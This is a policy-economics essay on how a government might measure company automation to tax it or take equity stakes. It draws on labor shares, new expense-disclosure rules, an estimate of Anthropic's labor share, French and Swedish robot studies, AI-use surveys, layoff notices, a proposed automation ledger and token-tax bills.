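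Markups and automation often rise together, which makes it harder to know which of them lowered a company's labor share. When demand for a product surges, a company may raise its prices and also buy robots to keep up with orders. Its labor share falls, and automation appears to be the cause even if higher prices caused the whole drop. Moving labor-intensive production to a poorer country also lowers the share in a way that looks like automation, because the remaining work uses more machinery.

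To separate these causes, Cheng and colleagues used a 2018 survey of 1,618 manufacturers in China. Under the industrial program "Made in China 2025", local governments subsidized robots and computer-controlled machines at rates that varied by city and industry. As long as officials did not base the subsidies on demand for the companies' products, the researchers could use the resulting price differences to estimate how companies respond when only the price of automation changes.

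The elasticity of substitution between automation equipment and workers with conventional tools is estimated at 3.8, with a range of 3 to 4.5. When the equipment becomes 1% cheaper relative to the conventional method, companies that already automate use about 3.8% more of it relative to that method. A 10% price cut would raise spending on automation by roughly a third relative to spending on the conventional method. Automation therefore substantially lowers labor's share of a company's value added.

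The study supports the idea behind a labor-share test but doesn't provide the test itself. It estimates a response from differences among many companies, under subsidies that happened to vary. A tax office would have to decide what one company's labor share would have been if it had not automated, without an otherwise identical company for comparison.

The size of a company matters too. According to figures by Kehrig and Vincent that Cheng and colleagues cite, the labor share in US manufacturing fell from 61% in 1960 to 41% in the 2000s, while the labor share of the typical manufacturer rose. The same happened in retail and wholesale trade.

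An industry's labor share can fall while the share rises at most of its companies, because large companies count for more in the total. Imagine an industry with nine small companies, each with a value added of 10 and a payroll of 7, and one large company with a value added of 110 and a payroll of 66. The industry's labor share is 129/200, or about 65%. Now suppose each small company raises its payroll to 7.2 and the large one automates and cuts its payroll to 50, while value added stays the same at all ten. The industry's labor share falls to about 57%, although it has risen at nine of the ten companies.

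A plausible reason for the real pattern is that automation requires a large upfront investment, which pays off sooner for a company that can spread it over more sales. As equipment gets cheaper, the biggest companies automate more tasks while the median company changes little. Customers may also move to large companies that already had low labor shares or high markups, which lowers the industry's labor share even if no company changes how it works. From 1982 to 2012, this shift of customers is estimated to have played a minor part in manufacturing, where cheaper capital replaced labor, but an important one in retail.

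A single labor-share cutoff for all companies would mostly select large companies in industries that need a lot of equipment. Automation would often explain the low labor shares in manufacturing, but in retail a low share might just as well reflect a successful chain that took customers from smaller shops. Comparing each company with its own past would be better, though outsourcing and price increases would still distort the results.

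### What companies have to disclose

Most American companies don't publish the total they pay their employees. Their income statements usually group costs by purpose, such as research, sales or administration, and each group mixes salaries with rent, software and consultants' fees. Most listed companies report how many people they employ and what the median employee earns, but multiplying the two doesn't give the payroll, because a few very large salaries can push the average far above the median.

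A new rule will close much of this gap. On November 4, 2024, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, issued a standard called ASU 2024-03. It requires more detail in the footnotes but doesn't change the income statement itself, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*. If an expense line contains employee compensation, which includes pay in shares, the company has to show how much. It has to do the same for purchases of inventory, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets such as patents, and depletion of natural resources, according to Deloitte's *5.12 Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*.

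Companies must follow the rule in annual reports for years that begin after December 15, 2026, and in quarterly reports a year later, according to Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard*. They may start earlier. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first required figures will cover 2027 and come out in early 2028. Accountants are still working out the details, and Deloitte added new answers to its *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* on September 30, 2026.

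The rule doesn't require a total for purchases from other companies, which the labor-share formula needs. But there is another way to reach value added. Whatever a company doesn't spend on purchases ends up as pay, as depreciation and amortization, or as operating profit, apart from smaller items such as property taxes. So one can add these up:

gross value added ≈ pay + depreciation and amortization + operating profit

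In the starting case, this is 45 + 0 + 15 = 60, as before. Once the footnotes appear, anyone will be able to estimate a listed American company's labor share in a few minutes.

The footnotes will not separate payments to contractors from payments to AI vendors, though, because bills for outside services stay in a remainder that the company only has to describe in words. Manufacturers also have some choice about when to report payroll, since part of it goes into goods still unsold at the end of the year. KPMG's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* (2024) explains that a company chooses a basis for breaking down such costs and must then apply it consistently. A factory that pays its workers 45 but sells only two thirds of what they made could report labor costs of 45 or 30, depending on the basis it chose.

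Only public business entities have to comply, which roughly means companies that sell securities to the public. Private companies in the United States generally don't publish accounts. In Britain, by contrast, limited companies file accounts in a public register, and medium-sized and large ones must state their spending on wages, social security and pensions even if they are private. Small companies may leave these figures out. The European Union has similar rules for medium-sized and large companies, and the international standards that most listed companies outside the United States use require companies to report the total they spend on employee benefits. A British engineering company with 300 employees may therefore disclose more about its payroll than a private American AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

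### Anthropic's labor share in one quarter

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it published enough to roughly calculate its labor share. Its updated prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, includes results for July to September. Revenue was $16.956 billion and the operating loss was $567 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Employee compensation was $1.7 billion, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*.

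Net value added is pay plus operating profit. Pay of $1.7 billion minus the loss of $0.57 billion leaves $1.13 billion, which would make the labor share 150%. This is misleading because the loss includes a $2.0 billion charge for Anthropic's matching of employees' donations to charity. A donation doesn't buy anything from another company, so it is best to treat it as a gift out of profit and add it back. Value added is then $3.13 billion and the labor share is 54%. Someone who considered the matched donations an employee benefit would add them to pay instead and get 118%.

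Stock pay creates a smaller uncertainty, because the $1.7 billion may or may not include it. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, gives an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.54 billion, which excludes the cost of stock pay and non-cash donations. Subtracting the $2.0 billion for donations from the gap between this profit and the reported loss leaves about $1.1 billion of stock pay. If the $1.7 billion doesn't include it, total pay is $2.8 billion, value added is $4.2 billion and the labor share is 66% instead of 54%. The 54% is more likely, because Kabir puts average compensation at $106,920 per employee a month, or almost $1.3 million a year, which would be hard to believe as salary alone.

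The range of 54% to 66% also assumes that the pay figure covers all employees, that Anthropic recorded none of their pay as an investment, and that taxes such as property tax were too small to matter. The calculation should start from the operating loss, not the net loss of $23.3 billion, because most of the net loss has nothing to do with production. That part came from an accounting charge for the rising value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

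A quicker method, subtracting only the largest expense from revenue, makes the labor share too low because it leaves out Anthropic's other suppliers. Sacra reports $9.86 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, which would leave $7.1 billion and a labor share of 24%. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a sales cost. That cut is value added by the cloud company, so it should be subtracted too.

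Anthropic's labor share of 54% would be close to the 52.8% for all US nonfarm businesses, although the 52.8% is before depreciation. Anthropic's product can replace workers at other companies, but its own labor share would be ordinary because it pays its staff so much. The compensation figures imply only about 5,300 employees. If Anthropic paid the same people half as much and kept the difference, its labor share would be 27%, even though people and machines would be doing the same work as before.

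Revenue per employee is no better a measure of automation. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points to the company's rise from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million per employee in a year as a sign of what an "AI-native" company can look like. But Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. A wholesaler with a small staff and expensive goods can have very high revenue per employee without using any AI.

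Changes in Anthropic's costs and prices could also move its labor share by several points in one quarter. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. If it had paid a fifth less for the same computing, value added would have been $1 billion higher and the labor share 41% instead of 54%. Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. If usage had been the same without them, the labor share would have been 46%.

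Anthropic has rented nearly all of its computers so far, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found capital spending of just $482 million in the first half of 2026. The company is now starting to buy chips for some of its data centers. If it had owned 25% of the computing it used in the third quarter, at the same yearly cost, about $2.5 billion of rent would have become depreciation. The gross labor share would have fallen to 30%, while the net share would have stayed at 54%.

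## Counting robots, AI use and job cuts

A tax office that cannot measure a company's automation from its payroll could look for the machines instead. When a factory imports a robot, the customs service records the purchase, the factory's accountant adds the robot to the balance sheet, and the company claims a tax deduction. AI software leaves fewer such records, so researchers have mostly asked companies whether they use it. Officials could also ask employers why they cut jobs.

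| Record | Who keeps it | What it leaves out | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs declarations | Customs service | Domestic purchases, most leased machines, nearly all software | Yes, against invoices |
| Robot suppliers' client lists | The suppliers | Suppliers that keep their lists private, secondhand sales | Yes, against the buyer's accounts |
| Tax deductions for equipment | Tax authority | Companies that don't claim, equipment outside the rule | Yes, as in any tax audit |
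| Equipment on the balance sheet | The company | Rented machines, and what each machine does | The value, but not the purpose |
| Patents | Patent office | Use of other companies' inventions | Ownership, but not use |
| Business surveys | Statistical agency | Companies that don't answer or don't know | Hardly ever |
| Layoff notices | Labor department | Small cuts, jobs left unfilled | The number of jobs, but rarely the reason |

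### Robots in French factories

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) combined a Ministry of Industry survey, client lists from French robot suppliers, customs data and tax files to find out which French manufacturers had bought industrial robots. The tax files helped because France let companies deduct the cost of a robot faster than usual, and companies had to claim the deduction.

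The study found that 598 of the 55,390 manufacturers active from 2010 to 2015, or about 1%, had bought robots. Those companies accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment and value added. Of the companies in the top 1% of their industry by sales, 13% had bought robots, while almost none in the bottom fifth had.

A tax office could make a similar list and audit 598 companies one by one. But the list only shows which companies bought robots, so a factory with one welding arm counts the same as a car plant with a thousand. If officials wanted the public's stake to rise with automation, they would also need to know how many robots each company has and roughly what each robot does.

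The researchers then compared changes at the robot buyers and the other companies over the five years, adjusting for industry, location, starting size and productivity. Value added grew about 20% more at the robot buyers, and total hours worked 10.9% more. Their labor share fell by 4.3 percentage points relative to the others. Production workers also became a slightly smaller part of the workforce.

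Total pay can still rise at such a company, as it can in a whole economy. If value added grows from 100 to 120 while the labor share falls from 60% to 55.7%, payroll grows from 60 to about 67.

These figures describe what happened at companies that bought robots, which may differ from what the robots caused. A company that expects to grow has more reason to buy one, so it might have hired people anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When the researchers weighted companies by employment, so that larger ones counted for more, the fall in the labor share shrank to 2.7 points and the extra growth in hours shrank to 5.4%.

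### The jobs lost at a competitor

Companies that buy robots may also grow by taking customers from other companies. A robot lowers a company's costs, the company lowers its prices, and customers switch to it. Economists call this business stealing, although it is ordinary competition. French exporters that bought robots cut their prices relative to others.

To measure the effect on competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much each company's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. A company that sold mainly in markets where robot buyers had a large share counted as heavily exposed. When robot-buying competitors held 10 percentage points more of the market, a company's hours of work fell by 2.5%, but its labor share did not change.

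For the average industry in the sample, where robot buyers held about 20% of the market, the researchers estimated that robot adoption reduced total employment by 3.2%. Growth at the robot buyers raised industry employment by 0.7%, while losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9%.

This is a serious problem for any qualifying test based on job losses inside a company. In this example, the companies that bought robots were hiring, and the job cuts happened at companies that had bought none. If officials took shares from companies for shrinking their workforce, they would take them from businesses that had just lost their customers. A test based on the labor share would at least identify the robot buyers, but the size of the fall in that share would not measure the 3,900 jobs lost elsewhere.

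Officials could try to assign those jobs to the companies that bought robots, but each company's bill would depend on whether officials divided the jobs by sales, by growth or by number of robots. The estimate's margin of error is also wide, running from a loss of about 0.4% of competitors' hours to about 4.6% for the same 10-point increase. The estimate shows that competitors probably lose work, but it is too imprecise to price a stake in a particular company. It also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries.

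The French data also show why a cutoff based on a low labor share would be a poor substitute for a list of robots. Robot buyers started out with slightly higher labor shares than other companies of their size. From 2010 to 2015, the labor share of French manufacturing fell by 0.93 points even though the average company's labor share rose, as in the imaginary industry of ten companies. Most of the fall came from robot buyers, which were large to begin with and then grew while their labor shares dropped.

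### What counts as an automating machine

Robots make up less than 0.3% of total spending on equipment, according to an estimate cited in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2021). Conveyor belts, automatic cutting machines and laboratory samplers also do work that people would otherwise do. The paper therefore covers a much wider range of machines, using data on all French manufacturing companies from 1995 to 2017.

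Researchers measured automation in three ways. The value of industrial equipment and tools on the balance sheet covers every company but doesn't show what the machines are. Electric motor power covers machines that stay plugged in during production, such as robotic arms, but not battery-powered ones, such as electric forklifts. Customs records identify the type of machine in detail, but only for companies that import.

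When companies invested in more of this equipment, they employed more people, including unskilled industrial workers. Their sales and profits also rose, and consumer prices fell. Aghion and colleagues found no detectable change in wages or the labor share. But jobs appeared and disappeared faster inside the companies, so a stable or growing headcount does not mean every worker kept their job.

To check that automation caused these changes, the researchers looked for cases where machines became cheaper or better for reasons unrelated to the French buyer. Suppose one French food company has long bought its machines from Germany and a competitor has bought from Italy. If German machine makers improve faster than Italian ones, the first company can automate more cheaply than the second. The researchers inferred such improvements from the machine makers' sales to other European countries, so that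 French demand would not affect the measure. Among importers, 10% more automation led to about 4% more employment.

Aghion and colleagues also found business stealing, since employment fell at the competitors of automating companies. Yet employment rose in French industries that automated more, although the effect was significant only in industries that compete heavily with imports. The French companies probably took many of their new customers from foreign competitors. If so, a French fund that demanded shares from the automating companies as compensation would be paying French citizens for jobs lost abroad.

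The two studies of France reach different results on the labor share, and the wider definition of automation is only one possible reason. They also cover different years, and Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms that bought robots with firms that didn't, while Aghion and colleagues looked at the amount of equipment. The study that found no detectable change could also have missed a small fall. But a tax office would have to choose one of these definitions, and whether automation appears to lower the labor share at all could depend on that choice.

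In *Are Robots Special?*, Choi and Maassen tested how much the definition matters by applying both definitions to the same companies. They linked Swedish manufacturers' accounts to their import records for 2012 to 2016. At the 68 companies that imported robots, value added rose by about 31% and the labor share fell by about 17 percentage points, compared with similar companies that imported other equipment. Employment rose by about 13% and average pay by 9%. These measures moved in the same direction as in the French results for robots, but the labor share fell four times as much.

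They then repeated the analysis for a broad class of automation equipment instead of robots, which 549 companies had imported. The labor share fell by only 3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. When they split equipment into hundreds of detailed customs codes, some kinds of pump, some stationary diesel engines and ultrasound scanners were associated with larger changes than robots were.

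With so many codes, a few will produce large effects by chance. However, every code with a clear effect on both value added and the labor share showed value added rising and the labor share falling, a pattern that chance alone would not produce. Most machines may replace labor to some degree. Alternatively, companies may buy machines when they are expanding, while their payrolls lag behind their sales. In that case, the fall in labor share attributed to robots might also be an effect of growth.

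The ordinary meaning of automation does not settle whether a pump counts. A pump does work that people might otherwise do by carrying water in buckets. If the law counts pumps, almost every factory has automated. If it lists particular machines, someone has to explain why a factory owes shares for a robot but not for a pump, even when the factory's labor share fell more after it installed the pump.

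The Swedish customs data include all imports from outside the European Union, but imports from within it only above a certain value. They also miss machines made in Sweden, where ABB, one of the world's largest robot makers, has a robot factory in Västerås. A manufacturer could buy its robots there without appearing among the 68.

### Patents and surveys of AI use

These records are little help in measuring AI use. A company that subscribes to an AI service imports no machine and often adds nothing to its balance sheet. The French balance-sheet measure leaves out computers, because French accounting rules list them as office equipment. An insurer that replaced half its clerks with software would not count as automated under that measure.

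Patents are easy to check, and researchers now use software to identify the ones that describe automation. But patents identify the inventors of a technology rather than the companies that use it. A bakery may replace its packers with a machine patented by the manufacturer and hold no patent itself. A test based on patents would therefore apply mainly to producers of automation, much as the Sanders bill does.

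The alternative is to ask companies what technology they use. In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 companies about their use of AI, robots, specialized software, cloud computing and equipment that performs a fixed task automatically. The questions covered 2016 to 2018. About 3% of companies used AI and 2% used robots. Because large companies used these technologies more often, the share of workers whose employers used them was much higher, from 12% to 64% depending on the technology.

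Economists from the Census Bureau and several universities analyzed the answers in *Automation and the Workforce* (2022). Automating tasks was one of several reasons companies gave for adopting the technologies. Adopters had higher output per worker and lower labor shares than similar companies, but they reported limited or mixed effects on their number of employees. The answers predate ChatGPT, but they show that a company can say it bought a technology to automate work and still be unable to say whether it employs fewer people as a result.

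The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a voluntary survey conducted every two weeks, since September 2023. The share of businesses that used AI rose from 3.7% that month to 5.4% the following February and to about 10% by the fall of 2025. Late that year, the bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function. The share rose to about 17%. Most of that increase came from the new wording, which also counted companies that used AI only for tasks such as marketing or bookkeeping.

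In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, an even higher share, about 70%, said their companies used AI. Large companies have more weight in these surveys than in the Census Bureau's figure, which counts all companies equally. More than 80% of the executives reported that AI had not affected their company's employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. AI use would therefore be nearly useless as a qualifying test, because it would include most large companies, and most of those would report no job losses.

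An auditor could hardly check these answers anyway, because US law prohibits the Census Bureau from giving a company's responses to tax officials. Companies answer partly because their responses are confidential. A tax office would have to run its own survey, and the prospect of being taxed would influence executives' answers.

Researchers can avoid relying on executives' opinions by matching AI use to employment records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect, such as accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official data on pay and hours at 7,000 workplaces. They found that AI use had almost no average effect on pay or hours through 2024, and could rule out changes of more than a percent or two. The records are good because Danish employers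 report pay to the tax authority, but the data on who used AI still came from a survey.

Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job advertisements to identify which of about 285,000 American companies had adopted AI. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, while senior employment continued to grow. Adopters mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing them.

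An official could look up the same advertisements, but a company that buys a finished AI product may never post one. Companies that hire such specialists may also differ from others in ways that affect their junior hiring. Both studies end before companies began to give AI agents tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so the small or narrow effects they found may not last. The American result matters here mainly because the jobs disappeared through reduced hiring, and a company that stops hiring graduates has no layoffs to report.

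### What employers report when they cut jobs

New York's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to notify officials 90 days before a mass layoff. In March 2025, the state's labor department added a question to the notice form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

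More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as the economy, bankruptcy, the end of a contract or a move. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still put the count at zero on December 3.

Employers cite AI much more freely when they announce job cuts to the public. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks such announcements, counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the United States from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These made up 21% of all announced cuts in the 2026 period. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so its proportional share would be around 8,500. The periods covered by the announcements and the notices overlap only in part, and some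 of the announced cuts may have been too small to require a notice. Even so, it is hard to believe that the true figure for New York is zero.

The legal duty is unclear, which probably explains some of the gap. New York added the question to its form without changing the law. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether they have to answer and whether AI must be the only cause of the layoffs or can be one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance the checkbox will be only a formality.

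The announcements are not a reliable count either. An executive who blames AI for job cuts sounds more forward-looking to investors than one who blames weak sales. Some of the 142,393 jobs may have been cut for reasons other than AI, and some of the New York layoffs may have involved AI. An auditor could use payroll records to confirm how many people left. To confirm the reason, the auditor would have to read budgets and internal messages and judge what the company would have done without AI.

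Many job cuts never appear on the form because they are too small to require a notice. New York requires one when an employer lays off at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of a site's staff, or at least 250 at a site of any size. *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a nurses' union's claim that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had replaced 12 nurses with AI. If the union is right, this is a clear case of automation, but it is too small to count as a mass layoff. *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that Molly Kinder, who co-chairs the governor's commission on the future of work, expects office jobs to disappear one or two at a time.

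New York's legislature passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, in 2026, and on August 27 its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. The bill would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers they displaced, hours they cut, jobs they created and positions they left unfilled because of AI, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Counting unfilled positions would capture the hiring slowdown that layoff notices miss. The labor department would publish only totals by industry, region and company size, so the public could use the data to track the economy but not to identify which companies had cut jobs.

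Another New York bill comes closer to a legal test for automation. It defines technological displacement as the loss within a year of positions, or of hours equal to at least 25% of total workforce time, "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology. Employers would have to describe the tasks they planned to automate and name the supplier. Willful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. The penalty would give employers a much stronger reason to answer than a checkbox does, but whoever enforces the law would still have to decide whether automation caused the losses in "substantial part".

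Two other states have changed their layoff notices. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a similar law on September 30 that takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a statewide summary every quarter. According to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the state left its size thresholds and penalties unchanged, so small cuts will stay out of its summary too.

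Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, and in July two senators, one from each party, called for better federal data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

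Both versions of the bill were still pending in early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Like the Sanders bill, the reporting bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Even complete and honest reports would miss the jobs lost to business stealing. In the French example, a company that bought robots could truthfully report that it had hired people, while a competitor that lost customers to it could report that it had cut jobs because of falling sales and had automated nothing. The 3,900 lost jobs would appear in the labor department's files, but the files would not link them to any company that had automated.

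## Crediting output to AI through logs and tokens

AI software can record its own work in more detail than a survey or a layoff notice can. A log can show which task a program performed, when it ran and how much computing it used. Some researchers want to tax companies based on such logs. Others would tax tokens, the small units of text or data in which AI companies count and bill the use of their models. Logs and token counts are good evidence that a machine did something, but it is harder to work out from them how much of a company's output the machine produced, or whether a person would otherwise have done the work.

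### A register, a ledger and a rate

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind, a system for taxing automated work called CivicDividendOS. The system starts with a register of every software agent above a certain level of computing and every robot above a certain level of torque. Each entry lists the machine's owner, place of operation, type of task, energy and computing use, and output. The entry is called a passport, but it gives the machine no legal standing, and the owner owes the tax.

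Officials would then keep a ledger that divides the value added by each piece of work, such as a day's deliveries, among five contributors: human labor, AI software, robots, data, and ordinary capital such as vans and buildings. The shares must add up to 100 percent. To find them, Syed and colleagues suggest switching off one AI component and seeing how far output falls, comparing many companies statistically, or calculating Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. The tax base would be the value credited to AI and robots, minus allowed costs such as electricity, cloud computing and wear on the machines.

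The tax rate starts from a fixed base. It rises with the share of work taken from people, the company's market power, local job losses, the environmental harm from computing and lost payroll tax. It falls, but not below zero, if the company trains workers, creates new kinds of jobs, gives its employees shares or uses AI in ways that raise their productivity and pay.

To apply such a rate, officials need to tell automation from augmentation. CivicDividendOS includes a classifier that labels each piece of work as substitution, augmentation, a new task or a replacement for safety. It also estimates the probability that human hours fell, given the AI and robots in use and the characteristics of the company and its industry. French manufacturers that bought robots would probably have scored low on this measure, since their hours rose while their competitors' hours fell. The term for local job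 losses might cover some of the harm to competitors, but Syed and colleagues don't explain how officials would assign those losses to a particular company.

They illustrate the system with a delivery company that used to employ 100 dispatchers and drivers. It now has 30 human couriers, 40 AI dispatch agents and 50 delivery robots, and its value added is $1,000,000 a month. The ledger credits 30% of this to people, 25% to AI, 30% to robots, 5% to data and 10% to ordinary capital. AI and robots together account for 55%, or $550,000. After deducting $50,000 of allowed costs, the company owes tax on $500,000.

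| Part of the rate | Percentage points | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12.0 | $60,000 |
| 70 of 100 positions cut | +5.6 | +$28,000 |
| Retraining for 40 of the displaced workers | −3.0 | −$15,000 |
| Fewer traffic accidents | −2.0 | −$10,000 |
| Total | 12.6 | $63,000 |

Of the $63,000, 40% would go toward lower payroll taxes for the remaining couriers, and the other 60%, or $37,800, would go into a public wealth fund. The fund would pay for citizens' dividends, support for displaced workers, education and public services.

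Syed and colleagues assumed the 55% rather than measuring it at a real company or deriving it from invented logs. The bill depends on this figure more than on anything else, and each percentage point moves it by $1,260 a month. If an auditor credited AI and robots with 40% of the value, the company would owe $44,100, and at 70% it would owe $81,900. If the company had bought the same machines without cutting any positions or retraining anyone, it would still owe $50,000, so the charge is mainly a tax on value credited to machines, with a modest adjustment for lost jobs.

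The example also leaves out the part of the formula that covers lost payroll tax, even though the company's payroll fell by 70%. It puts the discount for fewer accidents in the term that the formula reserves for the environmental cost of computing. Both are small matters in an illustration, but a company's lawyers would argue about them.

Syed and colleagues also describe a simulated economy with 10,000 households, in which they intend to compare their system with six alternatives over 50 years. They report the findings only in words. For example, they say that the system stabilizes public revenue and reduces poverty when labor's share of income falls by more than 40%, but they don't say by how much. Even better figures wouldn't show how to measure automation at a real company, because an auditor there has to find out how workers and machines combine to produce output, whereas the builder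 of a simulation decides this.

Even this very elaborate plan for measuring automation uses its ledger to set a cash tax, not to determine which companies owe the public shares. Companies that receive major public research grants, public computing or government contracts would hand over 1% to 5% of their equity. A company with no such support would owe no shares, however much of its output came from machines.

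### What people and AI make together

The percentages in the ledger are hard to determine because people and machines often produce more together than separately. Suppose a person working alone makes goods worth 20, an AI system working alone makes goods worth 30, and together they make goods worth 100. Without the person, output would drop by 70, so one could say the person contributes 70. Without the AI, it would drop by 80, so the AI contributes 80. These marginal contributions add up to 150, which is 50 more than the two actually made.

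The Shapley value, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, solves the arithmetic problem. It credits each contributor with the output it adds when contributors join the work one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Person adds | AI adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then AI | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| AI, then person | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Average | 45 | 55 | 100 |

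The person gets credit for 45 and the AI for 55. The method treats both alike and divides all of the output between them, which makes it attractive for a ledger. But the result depends on what each could have done alone. Suppose a new version of the AI can make 80 by itself, while the two together still make 100. The person now adds 20 whether counted first or second, so the person's credit falls from 45 to 20. Under CivicDividendOS, the company's tax base would rise by 25 before costs, even though the person does the same work and the company sells the same goods.

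A tax based on this credit would charge the company for work that AI could take over, whether or not it has. The Shapley value does reflect a real change, because if the AI can make 80 alone, the company needs the person less and the person's bargaining position is weaker. But nobody has lost a job, and the company hasn't earned anything extra.

The answer also depends on how one counts the contributors. With the original numbers, if the AI consists of two programs that are useless without each other and the ledger lists them separately, the same calculation credits the programs together with 63 of the output of 100 and the person with 37. If the ledger instead lists one AI system and two workers who depend on each other in the same way, the AI gets 47 of the same output and the workers together get 53. A company could therefore lower its bill by listing its software as one system and its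 staff as many separate contributors, and the log could be accurate either way.

Five contributors can be ordered in 120 ways, and the calculation needs the output of 31 combinations, from couriers alone to all five together. The delivery company's accounts show the output of only one, the combination it uses. Someone has to estimate the other 30, including what robots would deliver without dispatch software and what data would produce with no people or machines to use it.

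Switching off the AI would show how much output depends on it, but the result would vary with how long it stayed off. If the delivery company turned off its dispatch agents tomorrow, it might deliver almost nothing that day, because it has dismissed its human dispatchers. Within six months, it could hire new ones and deliver nearly as much as before. A one-day test would therefore credit the AI with most of the company's output, while a six-month test would credit it mainly with the cost of the dispatchers it replaced. The longer test is more relevant to a claim meant to compensate workers, but no company would leave its software off for six months for a tax audit.

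The credit also does not show who received the money. The ledger assigns $300,000 of the delivery company's value added to its couriers. If each courier costs the company $5,000 a month, their total pay is $150,000 and the labor share is 15%, half the 30% that the ledger credits to people. The owners may keep the other $150,000, and the automation tax would not apply to it.

### A tax on tokens

A token tax avoids dividing up a company's output because officials would charge for the use of AI, whatever the customer makes with it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax.

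*Position*, a paper by three Oxford researchers (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), gives the fullest technical plan. It proposes a tax set as a percentage of what a provider bills for tokens. Only providers above a revenue threshold would pay, and the money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, even if the developer and its data centers are elsewhere.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so as not to discourage investment. Their examples of untaxed uses include a chatbot sold by one business to another. The bank that replaced 5,000 employees with AI software is a business customer, so it would probably pay no token tax on that software, while a student who paid for AI help with an essay would be taxed.

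The U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on August 6, would tax large AI companies rather than give the public shares in them. As long as unemployment is 5% or less, the companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI, whichever is higher. The rates would rise with unemployment. The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

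The revenue measure would usually determine the bill. If officials value tokens at their selling price, 2% of token value exceeds 3% of revenue only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A company that gives much of its AI away could pass that threshold. With $200 million of tokens and $100 million of AI revenue, it would owe $4 million under the token measure and $3 million under the revenue measure. For most companies that sell AI at ordinary prices, the tax would be a sales tax that officials could collect without counting tokens.

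The same is largely true of the Oxford plan, since a tax set as a percentage of the bill depends on the amount charged rather than the token count. The token count matters when there is no separate price to tax, as with free services, flat subscriptions or AI bundled into other software. It would also matter if a government charged a fixed amount per token.

### Checking the count

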